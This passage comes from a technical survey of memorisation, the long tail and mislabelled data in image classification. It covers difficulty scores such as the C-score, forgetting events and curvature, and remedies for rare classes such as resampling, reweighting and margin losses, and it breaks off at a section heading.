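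*Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) compares the released CIFAR-100 memorisation scores with a geometric measure of how well the training set covers the region around each image. Images in well-covered regions tend to have low scores. This is expected if memorised images are isolated, although a mislabelled image can also be isolated from its labelled class.

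Memorisation also helps in self-supervised learning, which trains a network called an encoder to represent images without class labels. People then use the representations for other tasks. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) adapts the memorisation score to this case by comparing encoders trained with and without an image. Removing memorised images from the training data reduced performance on later tasks more than removing random ones, and larger encoders memorised more.

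### Suppressing memorisation and adding it

Removing an image takes away everything a network could have learned from it, so a cleaner test would keep all the images and change only how much the network memorises. Becker's group did this by training a network to make one of its output heads fail at predicting random labels.

Suppressing memorisation in this way raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points to 68.5%, while training accuracy fell. On CIFAR-100, test accuracy dropped even under a mild penalty. It also dropped when Becker and colleagues trained the type of network used for ImageNet on CIFAR-100, so the difference seems to come from the data. They suggest that with plenty of images per class, a network that can't memorise has to learn features that the class really shares, whereas with few, it learns features that the available images share by accident.

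To test this, they trained on smaller and smaller parts of ImageNet, and the penalty stopped helping. It should have helped more on small datasets, where networks memorise most, if memorising were simply a form of overfitting. The penalty did help considerably when they gave some images wrong labels, which a network can fit only by memorising. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025), a theoretical paper, reaches a similar conclusion about sample size. When a rare kind of problem has little data, an accurate learner must memorise nearly all the features of its examples. With more data, it can average out the noise and memorise fewer.

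The gain on ImageNet may not contradict the finding that memorised ImageNet images are useful, for two reasons. First, the penalty acted on the last layer, and the network moved some of its memorisation to earlier layers, where heads attached to layers 2 to 6 became better at predicting the random labels. When the penalty covered all twelve layers, memorisation fell throughout and test accuracy didn't improve. Second, the two studies measure different things. On CIFAR-100, the correlation between an image's memorisation score and how often heads predict its random label was only 0.08.

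Becker and colleagues see this low correlation as a weakness of the memorisation score, which in their view measures whether a network can generalise to an image from the others. If two unusual images resembled each other, both would get low scores even if the network memorised them, because training on either one is enough to get the other right. This is a fair criticism of the score as a general measure of memorisation, and it means that the counts above miss some memorised images. It matters less for testing Feldman's theory, which is mainly about singletons, where the question is whether a network could have got the label right without having seen the image.

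*ResMem* reports the reverse experiment, which adds memorisation. The method trains a network as usual, then stores the errors the network still makes on training examples. For a new example, it corrects the network's answer with the stored errors of the nearest neighbours in the training set. This improved test performance on several benchmarks, which suggests that the leftover errors carry some useful information.

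In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained networks on images with random labels. Networks with different starting weights memorised the same labels but disagreed about test images, whereas networks that learn real labels tend to agree. A nearest-neighbour classifier would give the same answers each time. Memorising a label therefore doesn't guarantee strong coupling. Random labels are an extreme case, though, because they give nearby images unrelated labels, and the CIFAR-100 pairs show that coupling does occur with real ones. Attri and Guth also found that networks sometimes needed to see each example fewer times to memorise it when the dataset was larger, even though the examples had nothing in common. That would be odd if a network stored each one separately.

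### Combining memorised examples

The theorem by Zhou and colleagues on new combinations of rare features depends on how heavy the tail is. It covers linear models in which feature $i$ appears with probability proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$.

The proof requires $\alpha > 1$ if the labels are exact and $\alpha > 2$ if they are noisy, so it doesn't cover Zipf's law, where $\alpha = 1$. It needs most examples to contain at most one rare feature. With a heavier tail, many examples contain several, and their effects can't be separated. In simulations with 1,000 examples and 10,000 features, errors were indeed higher at $\alpha = 1$.

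In their experiments with neural networks, Zhou and colleagues stacked three pictures of digits into one example and used the sum of the digits as the label. They chose ten handwritten characters from another collection, gave each a value from 0 to 9, and included each picture in exactly one training example. Each test example contained two of these pictures, which never appeared together in training. To prevent memorisation, they trained a second set of networks with strong weight decay, which pushes a network's weights towards zero. The table gives the loss on the test examples.

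| How the network handles the three pictures | Memorising | With strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts each separately and adds the results | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Represents each separately, combines them in a linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Represents each separately, combines them in a two-layer network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Processes all three together | 22.97 | 23.65 |

The network in the last row fitted the training examples about as well as the others and still failed, so the design matters as well as the memorising. The contrast between the columns is weaker evidence, because weight decay this strong affects much more than memorisation. The test also reused the same ten pictures, so it shows that networks can recombine what they have memorised, but not that they would recognise the same character in another person's handwriting. A separate experiment with rare nines did use new handwriting,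 and the first three designs did well there too, though training included several nines.

No one has shown the same effect in photographs, where an unusual posture and an unusual background aren't in separate channels. Zhou and colleagues add that memorising could harm composition if a rare feature is mislabelled or happens to occur with an unrelated one.

### When memorising does harm

Krueger et al. (2017), in *Deep Nets Don't Learn via Memorization*, argued that memorisation is unnecessary, partly because networks need more capacity to fit noise than real data and take longer to fit random labels. They made the same point about dropout as Arpit and colleagues, and Feldman's reply to that point applies here too.

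A more serious objection is that memorising rare cases can stop a network from learning the right rule. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, give the example of cows and camels. If most cows in the training set stand on grass and most camels on sand, a network first learns to classify by background, which works for most images but fails on the few cows on sand. Unless it can memorise those images, it has to learn to recognise the animal to get them right. Once it has memorised them, its training error reaches zero, and training no longer pushes it to learn what a cow looks like.

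Bayat and colleagues used a small simulation to test whether memorisation stops a model from learning the right feature. Each example had one feature that determined the label, another that was easier to learn but agreed with the label only 90% of the time, and, in some runs, random noise unique to that example. Without the noise, the model could not memorise individual examples and eventually learned the right feature. With the noise, it memorised the training examples where the easier feature was wrong, and failed on new examples of that kind. Since only the noise changed, this is good evidence that memorisation causes the failure, at least in such a simple setting. They also prove a version of the result for linear models.

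Their remedy makes a network concentrate on examples that other networks get wrong when not trained on them. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where a model does worst, from 47.2% to 90.5%. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds against land or water backgrounds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 88.1%, and the networks memorised fewer birds on the unusual background.

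These results are compatible with Feldman's theorem, which concerns average accuracy when the test data have the same distribution as the training data. In the simulation, the misleading feature agrees with the label 90% of the time in training but only half the time in testing. On CelebA, average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 92.4% as the worst group improved, so the ordinary network was still better on average. The two accounts also concern different kinds of rare example. An articulated bus looks unusual, so a network must see one to recognise it, whereas a cow on sand is still an ordinary cow, and a network that had learned to look at the animal would not need to memorise it. Bayat and colleagues accept that memorisation can be beneficial or even essential in other cases, but leave open how to tell these cases apart.

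## Finding rare examples without labels and telling them from mislabelled ones

ImageNet and CelebA have no labels showing which images are rare members of their class, so anyone looking for the tail inside a class has to infer it from how networks behave. The memorisation score does this, but even the subsampled estimate takes thousands of trained networks. Researchers have proposed many other scores, most of which need much less compute. All of them pick out images that are hard for networks, and an image can be hard because it is rare, because it is ambiguous or because its label is wrong.

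### The consistency score

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, asked how often a network gets an image right without having trained on it, and how this changes with the amount of training data. For an image $x$ with label $y$, let

$$C_n(x,y) = \Pr[\text{a network trained on } n \text{ other random examples predicts } y \text{ for } x].$$

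The consistency score, or C-score, is the average of $C_n$ over training set sizes. It is close to 1 for an ordinary picture of a chair, since a network can recognise it after training on only a few other chairs.

The C-score is closely related to the memorisation score. If the training set has $N$ examples, a network trained without $x$ has $N-1$ of them, so on average over training sets

$$\text{mem} = \Pr[\text{correct when trained on } x] - C_{N-1}(x,y).$$

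A network that fits its training data is always correct on images it has trained on, so the first term is 1 and the memorisation score is $1 - C_{N-1}$. If $C_n$ hardly changes with $n$, this is nearly the same as one minus the C-score. Otherwise the two can differ a lot. Suppose networks recognise an image 20% of the time when trained on a tenth of the data, and that this rises steadily to 90% with nine tenths. The C-score is 0.55, so one minus the C-score is 0.45, but the memorisation score is only about 0.1. The C-score is therefore also lower for images that a network learns to recognise only with a lot of data, even if the full dataset is enough.

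Computing the score exactly for CIFAR-10 would require training more than two trillion networks. Jiang and colleagues instead used nine subset sizes, from 10% to 90% of the data, and trained 2,000 networks for each, or 18,000 per dataset. For ImageNet they used only the 70% size, so their score there is essentially the second term of Feldman and Zhang's estimate.

Some of the lowest-scoring images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 seemed mislabelled, some were ambiguous, and some were unusual but correctly labelled, such as a burning "forest" and a fallen "bottle". Extra data could even make predictions worse for ambiguous images, because the network learned the general pattern better and applied it to the exceptions.

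Jiang and colleagues also looked for substitutes for the C-score that need less computation. The best was the probability that a network gives the correct label, averaged over a single training run. Its rank correlation with the C-score reached about 0.9, where 1 means that two scores put the images in the same order and about 0 means that they are unrelated. Measuring how close an image is to its neighbours in raw pixels was nearly useless, with correlations of at most 0.15.

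### Scores from a single training run

A forgetting event occurs when a network misclassifies a training image that it classified correctly the last time the image came up. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted these events, which requires little more than keeping a tally during ordinary training. Networks learned 92% of the MNIST images and 31% of the CIFAR-10 images without forgetting them in any of five runs. These included planes against a clear sky, while the most forgotten images had uncommon features. When the researchers randomly changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks forgot the images with changed labels most.

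Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2020), in *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*, look at how the network's use of each pixel changes during training. They save copies of the network, called checkpoints, and for each one compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every pixel. If $S_{t,p}$ is the gradient for pixel $p$ at checkpoint $t$, and $\mu_p$ is its mean over $K$ checkpoints, the pixel's score is

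$$v_p = \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}} \sum_{t=1}^{K} (S_{t,p} - \mu_p)^2,$$

which is the variance apart from a constant factor. They average this over the pixels and compare the result with other images of the same class. Three checkpoints are enough. Images with high scores tend to have cluttered backgrounds, odd camera angles or partly hidden objects. The checkpoints must come from late in training, because in the first three epochs (passes through the training data) the pattern was reversed and high scores went with easy images. The method also works with the network's predicted label in place of the true one, so it can rank images that have no class label at all.

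Agarwal and colleagues also shuffled 20% of the labels and found that the scores of those images differed from the rest with $p < 0.001$. With 50,000 images, even a tiny difference would reach that significance level, so the result is little evidence of how well the score picks out wrong labels.

Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measure how sharply the loss bends around an image. The idea is that a network which has memorised an exception often gives the right answer only in a small region around it. They nudge the image in random directions $v_i$, in which every entry is $+1$ or $-1$, and see how much the gradient of the loss $L$ changes:

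$$\text{Curv}(x) = \frac{1}{nT} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\lVert \nabla_x L_t(x + h v_i) - \nabla_x L_t(x) \big\rVert^2.$$

Here $T$ is the number of epochs, $h$ is the size of the nudge (0.001) and $n$ is the number of directions (ten). This takes one training run plus the extra gradient calculations. Averaging over epochs matters because curvature around the training images falls late in training, when the network becomes very confident about all of them.

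With the usual weight decay, curvature had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. These figures are less impressive than they look, because neither score can be negative and two unrelated non-negative scores can have a high cosine similarity. For example, it would be 0.5 if each score's standard deviation equalled its mean.

When Garg and colleagues trained without weight decay, 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature were duplicates with conflicting labels, which the memorisation scores had missed. One child, for example, was labelled "girl" in one copy and "baby" in the other. Curvature may be less useful for generative models. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, a 2026 paper with experiments on CelebA, reports that average curvature shows whether an image generator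 is memorising, but that an individual image's curvature doesn't predict how often the generator copies it.

### Five measures of typicality

In *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019) computed five scores that might reflect how typical an example is and studied where the scores disagree. They deliberately did not define a typical example.

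- Adversarial robustness is the size of the smallest change to the pixels that makes the network change its answer.
- Holdout retraining takes a trained network, trains it further on separate data and measures how much its output on the image shifts.
- Ensemble agreement compares the outputs of many networks of different sizes.
- Model confidence is the average probability that these networks give their top answer.
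- Privacy-preserving training finds the strongest level of differential privacy at which networks still classify the image reliably. Such training adds noise and limits the effect of each example, so networks lose rare images first.

The first two scores depend on how near the image is to the boundary between classes, and the next two depend on how confident the networks' predictions are. Holdout retraining needs only one extra round of training, while the last three scores need many networks.

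Comparing the scores separates rare images from bad ones better than a single difficulty score does, though imperfectly. Carlini and colleagues use the term "memorized exceptions" for images that networks classified confidently but that lay close to a decision boundary and were not learned under private training, such as a shirt that looks like a dress. These exceptions mix odd but correctly labelled shirts with mislabelled and ambiguous ones. Images that did well on the other scores but ranked in the worst quarter under privacy formed "uncommon submodes", which are close to what Feldman means by rare subpopulations. In MNIST, one submode contained every handwritten 1 with serifs in the training set.

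### How well the scores agree

*Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (Kwok, Anand and colleagues, 2024) compared ten scores on CIFAR-10, including forgetting events, variance of gradients and two of Carlini's five. With scores averaged over 40 training runs, every pair had a rank correlation above 0.6, and a single factor accounted for about 85% of the variation. A score that takes little compute can therefore often replace one that takes much more.

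Individual ranks are much less reliable. When Kwok and colleagues computed the same score twice, using five runs each time, a typical image moved 1,500 to 5,000 places, or 3% to 10% of the dataset. Agarwal and colleagues describe their score as stable because its standard deviation between runs was tiny, but the ranking can still be unstable if different images have very similar scores. Harder images varied more between runs, so the ranking is least stable at the hard end, which is the end that matters for finding tail examples.

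Human judgement agrees moderately with the scores. Carlini and colleagues showed 400 people grids of nine images from one class and asked for either the best or the worst example of the class. When choosing the worst MNIST digit, people picked an image from the tenth ranked least typical by adversarial robustness 25% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. People also found it easier to recognise bad examples than good ones. In a side study where everyone saw the same grids, they agreed on the worst image 80% of the time and on the best only 27%.

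Few studies compare scores with known frequencies, which would be the most direct test. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) did so in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, using CIFAR-100, which groups its classes into 20 broader ones of five each. They reduced the five subclasses to 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images, then trained networks to predict the broader class. They chose at random which subclass was rare and repeated this 20 times, so that rarity wouldn't be confused with difficulty. The time a network took to learn an image followed the size of its subclass closely. This is good evidence that learning speed can reveal rarity when all the labels are right.

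### Hard images are often mislabelled

In real datasets, wrong labels are concentrated among the hardest examples. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which people have since relabelled twice. All 66 misclassified the same 1,892 images. Of those that the relabelling could settle, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11% of all the validation images. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind someone looking for rare images wants.

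Each time Guo made the filter strict enough to halve the number of images that passed, by requiring more classifiers to fail or requiring them to fail on more views, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4. This happens because better classifiers get more of the hard images right but can't match a wrong label.

Two invented bus pictures in a dataset with ten classes show why one score can't separate the two kinds.

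| | Articulated bus, labelled "bus" | Ordinary bus, labelled "truck" |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained with the image predict its label | 100% | 100% |
| Networks trained without it predict its label | 10% | 10% |
| Memorisation score | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Other answers without it | 10% for each of nine classes | "bus" 90% |

If the second row is the same for every training set size, both images also have a C-score of 0.1. The last row gives one way to tell them apart. Networks make no consistent prediction for the articulated bus, but they agree on a class for the ordinary bus, and that class contradicts its label. This clue fails if a rare image resembles another class. For instance, networks might all classify the articulated bus as a train.

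Maini and colleagues instead train a network on half of the data until it fits perfectly, continue training on the other half, and record when it forgets each image from the first half. Suppose the network scores each bus picture's given label above the others by a margin of 1, and each new image shifts that margin by 0.01. The correctly labelled ordinary buses in the second half all push the mislabelled bus towards "bus", so the network forgets the wrong label after 100 of them. Nothing in the second half resembles the articulated bus, so the new images push its margin up or down roughly at random. After $m$ images it has typically moved by $0.01\sqrt{m}$, so a shift of 1 takes about 10,000 images. Maini and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models, in which the model eventually forgets both kinds of image but forgets the mislabelled ones much sooner.

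They tested the method after changing 10% of the labels at random. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random mislabelled image as more suspicious than a random correctly labelled one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| AUC for finding wrong labels | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of forgetting events | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Time taken to learn the image | 0.74 | 0.70 |
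| Average accuracy during first training | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average confidence during first training | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Time until forgotten in second training | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Learning and forgetting ranks combined | 0.96 | 0.93 |

Forgetting events are poor at detecting mislabelled images here, although Toneva and colleagues found them closely tied to wrong labels. Maini and colleagues suspect that networks learn many mislabelled images so late that they have little time left to forget them. Second-split forgetting alone detects mislabelled images no better than the best ordinary score, but it is better at keeping useful images. Removing the images that the network learned last lowered test accuracy more than removing random ones. Removing those it forgot first raised accuracy when some labels were wrong, and did less harm than random removal when none were.

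The method can wrongly flag rare examples as mislabelled, which matters for datasets like CelebA. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from planes, it quickly forgot planes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones. These images were correctly labelled, but the network had learned from the second half of the data to associate green with horses. A network trained on CelebA would probably forget blond men quickly too, because most of the other men would push it towards "not blond". A filter that discarded quickly forgotten images would then remove the group that most needs to be kept.

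### Using augmentation to separate the two kinds

D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021), in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, tried to separate rare images from mislabelled ones by giving the network more information about them. More data should help it learn a rare, correctly labelled image but can't fix a wrong label. New photographs of rare things are hard to get, so they used data augmentation, creating variants of existing images by flipping and cropping them at random.

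They built training sets that were 20% noisy, 20% atypical and 60% typical, from both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in two ways.

- In the frequency version, 10,000 images appeared once and counted as atypical, and another 10,000 had shuffled labels. The typical part was 15,000 images with two copies of each. The remaining 15,000 originals were left out.
- In the C-score version, the 10,000 images with the lowest C-scores counted as atypical. Another 10,000 had shuffled labels, and the other 30,000 were typical.

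D'souza and colleagues trained networks for 60 epochs and, in every epoch, ranked all the images by the probability the network assigned to their labels. They compared no augmentation, standard augmentation of every image, and targeted augmentation, which augmented every image for the first three epochs and then only the 20% with the lowest probabilities.

Without augmentation, the ranks of atypical and noisy images overlapped heavily, and by the end of training the two groups could not be told apart. Standard augmentation worked much better. The atypical images climbed in the ranking while the noisy ones stayed at the bottom until near the end, when they began to rise as the network memorised them. Targeted augmentation kept the two groups apart throughout. The evidence is plots of the ranks rather than a detection rate, so it is hard to compare with the AUC figures above.

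| Test accuracy | CIFAR-10, frequency | CIFAR-10, C-score | CIFAR-100, frequency | CIFAR-100, C-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 60.7% | 72.1% | 36.7% | 42.7% |
| Standard | 67.7% | 77.0% | 54.3% | 60.4% |
| Targeted | 83.1% | 85.4% | 48.8% | 56.4% |

D'souza and colleagues suggest that targeted augmentation gives the network extra chances to learn atypical images while preventing it from memorising noisy ones. The second effect may be larger. In their experiment, 20% of the images are noisy and the scheme augments the bottom 20%, so if the ranking is good, most of the augmented images are mislabelled. Constantly changing those images makes their labels hard to memorise. This would also explain why targeting did worse than standard augmentation on CIFAR-100, where each class has only a tenth as many images and the correctly labelled ones need augmentation more. In a real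 dataset nobody knows the share of wrong labels, so the cutoff would be a guess.

The frequency version is also a weak imitation of a long tail, because its atypical images are ordinary CIFAR pictures that appear once instead of twice. The C-score version is more realistic, but some of its atypical images may already have had wrong labels. The experiment is good evidence that augmentation slows the learning of random labels relative to correct ones, but weaker evidence that the method would recognise an unusual image, such as one of an articulated bus.

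### Cleaning and pruning a dataset

The survey by Li and colleagues divides the tail into three levels: rare classes, atypical images within a class, and noise. Each needs a different remedy. For example, a model may need better features or augmentation to recognise a lobster in a cluttered scene, while a crab labelled "lobster" needs a new label.

Some recent cleaning tools try to remove mislabelled images without also discarding hard but correctly labelled ones. In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that entropy, a measure of how uncertain a network's prediction is, can't separate the two kinds of skin photograph on its own because it stays high for both. So they add up each image's entropy over training, counting it as positive in epochs when the prediction matches the label and negative when it doesn't. If the entropy is 0.6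 throughout ten epochs, a mislabelled image whose label the network never predicts scores −6. A hard but correctly labelled image that the network gets right from the fifth epoch scores $-2.4 + 3.6 = 1.2$. To set a cutoff, they give a random subset of images a label for a class that doesn't exist, and flag any image that scores below the subset's average.

This procedure separates rare images from mislabelled ones only if the network learns the rare images' labels early enough. An image that is the only one from its subpopulation may take as long to learn as a mislabelled image, and the procedure discards every image it flags.

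Even a good detector flags many correct images when wrong labels are uncommon. Suppose 1,000 of 50,000 images are mislabelled, and a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. An AUC of 0.94 allows roughly this performance if the scores follow bell curves. The detector flags 800 mislabelled images and 4,900 correct ones, so if all flagged images are deleted, 86% of the deletions are mistakes. The correct images lost this way will mostly be hard ones, many of them from the tail.

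On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, Jiang and colleagues improved accuracy by removing the images with the lowest C-scores, but accuracy fell after they had removed about 10,000. They explain that the first images removed were mostly mislabelled and the next were rare but correctly labelled. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer wrong labels, removing low-scoring images was never better than removing random ones.

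Data pruning, which shrinks a dataset to save computation, often discards easy images. Toneva and colleagues removed the images that networks forgot least often, 30% of CIFAR-10 and 80% of MNIST, with almost no loss of accuracy. This keeps both the tail and the wrong labels. When they removed blocks of 5,000 images, accuracy generally fell more for blocks that networks forgot more often, but the drop was smaller again for the most forgotten block, which probably contained many mislabelled images.

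Keeping only hard images can lower accuracy when the training set is small. Carlini and colleagues trained networks on blocks of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images ranked by typicality. The best block began at the 60th percentile and gave 77% accuracy. Training on the least typical images gave poor accuracy, partly because about a tenth of them were memorised exceptions. With more than about 20,000 images, training on the least typical gave better results than training on the most typical.

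All these experiments report average accuracy, so anyone who prunes by difficulty would also need to test the network on rare images to know whether pruning has lowered accuracy on them.

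## Accuracy on rare classes and how it is raised

A network trained on a long-tailed dataset usually recognises common classes far better than rare ones. Average accuracy on a long-tailed test set can hide this gap, so researchers studying it use test sets with the same number of images in every class. By 2020, simple corrections had raised accuracy on the rarest classes of ImageNet-LT from under 10% to about 27%, with some loss of accuracy on the common ones. Models pretrained on web images have since done much better, partly because many classes that are rare in these datasets are common on the web.

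### Testing every class equally

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World*, built ImageNet-LT and Places-LT and divided their classes by number of training images. Many-shot classes have more than 100, medium-shot classes have 20 to 100, and few-shot classes have fewer than 20. A plain ten-layer network trained on ImageNet-LT correctly classified 40.9% of the many-shot test images, 10.7% of the medium-shot ones and 0.4% of the few-shot ones.

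The error rate on a balanced test set is the balanced error, the average of the error rates of the $L$ classes:

$$\text{BER} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{y=1}^{L} \Pr[\text{wrong answer} \mid \text{true class } y].$$

Balanced error and ordinary error can favour different classifiers. Suppose that of every 1,000 vehicles photographed in a city, 950 are buses and 50 are trams. In 10% of the bus pictures and half of the tram pictures, the vehicle faces the camera and the rails are out of sight, so nobody can tell which it is. A classifier that gets all the clear pictures right still has to choose an answer for the 95 ambiguous buses and 25 ambiguous trams.

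| Answer for ambiguous pictures | Buses right | Trams right | Accuracy on the city's mixture | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bus" | 100% | 50% | 97.5% | 75% |
| "Tram" | 90% | 100% | 90.5% | 95% |

Both rows are based on the same information about the pictures. Choosing "bus" gives the fewest mistakes on the city's own photographs, while choosing "tram" is better if both classes matter equally. Several of the remedies below work largely by making a network predict rare classes more often, so they can raise the balanced score while causing more mistakes on the natural mixture. The choice of test set matters a great deal on ImageNet-LT, because its few-shot classes make up about 14% of a balanced test set but at most 2.4% of the training images.

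### An early test on birds

Van Horn and Perona (2017), in *The Devil is in the Tails*, measured how much accuracy on a class depends on its number of images. They used photographs that birdwatchers had posted on eBird, and never put one photographer's pictures of a species in both the training and test sets. They fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet, using training sets in which every species had the same number of images. The table shows the error rates.

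| Images per species | 10 species | 100 species | 1,000 species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44.4% | 60.0% | 66.8% |
| 100 | 26.0% | 29.8% | 28.5% |
| 1,000 | 11.4% | 12.7% | not tested |
| 10,000 | 4.0% | not tested | not tested |

Ten times as many images cut the error at least in half in every case but one. Van Horn and Perona also conclude that adding species does little harm if there are enough images. That holds at 100 images per species, but at ten images the error rises by 22 points between 10 and 1,000 species, so having many classes makes scarcity worse. (The figures for ten species are rough, since they rest on 300 test images.)

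They then trained a classifier on 550,692 images of 2,215 species, with a long tail modelled on eBird's, and its error was 48.6%. They estimate that the same number of images spread evenly over the species would have given an error of about 27%. At the 2017 rate of collection, getting 10,000 images of each of the 2,000 most common species would have taken a century.

An easier approach is to add pictures of common species, which might improve accuracy on rare ones because all birds have beaks and feathers. Van Horn and Perona tested this with 1,000 species, keeping the rare ones at ten images each and adding images of the common ones.

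| Common species | Images of each | Accuracy on rare species | The same, with common species excluded as answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 33.2% | 33.4% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 34.8% | 37.8% |
| 100 | 10 | 34.0% | 35.0% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 38.6% | 50.9% |

The paper concludes from the third column that almost nothing carries over from common to rare species. But in the last column, where the network could not answer with a common species, training on 1,000 pictures of each of 100 common species raised accuracy on the rare ones by 16 points. Removing 100 possible answers makes the task easier, but doing so raised accuracy by only about one point when every species had ten images. The extra pictures had therefore taught the network something useful about rare birds, and most of the gain disappeared when common species were allowed as answers because the network mistook rare birds for common ones.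 Ten common species helped much less, however many pictures they had, which suggests that variety among the common classes matters.

### Resampling and reweighting

Networks train on small random batches of images, and the simplest remedy is to draw rare classes more often. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, write the probability of drawing an image from class $j$, which has $n_j$ of them, as

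$$p_j = \frac{n_j^q}{\sum_i n_i^q}.$$

With $q = 1$, every image is equally likely to be drawn, which is ordinary training. With $q = 0$, every class is equally likely, and $q = \tfrac12$ is a compromise. One can also lower $q$ gradually from 1 to 0 during training. The table gives 2019 accuracies on ImageNet-LT. Its last two rows use a different approach, discussed below.

| Accuracy on ImageNet-LT (%) | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | All |
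|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| Square-root sampling | 64.3 | 41.2 | 17.0 | 46.8 |
| Class-balanced sampling | 61.8 | 40.1 | 15.5 | 45.1 |
| Gradual change to class-balanced | 61.9 | 43.2 | 19.4 | 47.2 |
| Ordinary, then whole network retrained with class-balanced | 55.4 | 45.3 | 24.5 | 46.3 |
| Ordinary, then last layer retrained with class-balanced | 61.5 | 46.2 | 27.0 | 49.5 |

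With class-balanced sampling, each of the five images in ImageNet-LT's smallest class is drawn 256 times as often as an image from the largest class, and the network tends to overfit them. Discarding images from the common classes would also balance ImageNet-LT, but it would leave only 5,000 of the 115,800 images. Van Horn and Perona had already tried class-balanced sampling on birds and found no benefit. With 100 common species, it gave 33.5% accuracy on rare species, against 38.6% for ordinary sampling.

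Reweighting leaves the sampling alone and multiplies the loss on each image by a weight, most simply $1/n_j$. According to Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, such weights do badly on real long-tailed data because they ignore how much the images of a class repeat one another. The thousandth picture of a bus adds less than the tenth. They suppose that a class has $N$ distinct appearances and that $n$ images cover $E_n$ of them on average. The next image repeats something already covered with probability $E_n/N$, so

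$$E_{n+1} = 1 + \beta E_n, \qquad E_n = \frac{1 - \beta^n}{1 - \beta}, \qquad \beta = 1 - \frac1N.$$

"Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples" weights each image by $1/E_n$, where $E_n$ is the expected number of distinct appearances among a class's $n$ images and $N$ is the number of appearances the class could have. In ImageNet-LT, an image from the smallest class gets 256 times the weight of one from the largest under simple $1/n$ weighting, 145 times if $N = 1{,}000$ and 20 times if $N = 100$. Nobody knows $N$, so people tune it and use one value for all classes. The formula also treats all $N$ appearances as equally common. If a few views of a bus are common and many are rare, as Zhu's keypoint counts suggest, a large class will keep producing new appearances for longer than the formula predicts.

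Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) point out in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* that reweighting has little effect in networks that fit all their training images, because the loss it multiplies is already close to zero. Large weights can also make training unstable.

### Wider margins for rare classes

The margin of an image is the score a network gives its true class minus the highest score it gives any other class. Even if the network classifies every training image correctly, some may lie close to the boundary with another class, and slightly different images may fall on the wrong side. With only five training images of a class, the boundary could easily be in the wrong place, so it makes sense to keep it further away from them.

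Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, worked out how much further. Let $\gamma_j$ be the smallest margin in class $j$. Their bound on the error for that class is roughly proportional to $1/(\gamma_j \sqrt{n_j})$. With two classes, shifting the boundary widens one margin and narrows the other by the same amount, so the task is to minimise

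$$\frac{1}{\gamma_1\sqrt{n_1}} + \frac{1}{\gamma_2\sqrt{n_2}} \quad \text{with } \gamma_1 + \gamma_2 \text{ fixed}.$$

At the minimum, $\gamma_1^2\sqrt{n_1} = \gamma_2^2\sqrt{n_2}$, so each margin should be proportional to $n_j^{-1/4}$. A class with five images should have a margin four times as wide as one with 1,280. To get such margins, Cao and colleagues subtract $\Delta_y = C/n_y^{1/4}$ from the score $z_y$ of the correct class during training, which makes the network work harder on rare classes:

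$$-\log \frac{e^{z_y - \Delta_y}}{e^{z_y - \Delta_y} + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{z_j}}.$$

Widening the rare class's margin narrows the common class's, and $C$ needs tuning. The derivation covers only two classes that the model separates perfectly, and it minimises a bound on the error instead of the error itself. Cao and colleagues note that a tighter bound may hold for large networks, which would change the exponent to $-\tfrac13$ and the ratio from four to about six.

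Cao and colleagues also found that resampling or reweighting from the start gave worse features than ordinary training, so they delayed reweighting until late in training, when the network changes only slightly. In a 2020 comparison by Menon's team, the margins alone cut the balanced error on iNaturalist 2018 from 38.7% to 35.4%, and adding delayed reweighting cut it to 32.0%. On ImageNet-LT, the margins cut the error by only one point. However, Kang's group could not reproduce the iNaturalist results that Cao's group had reported.

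### Logit adjustment

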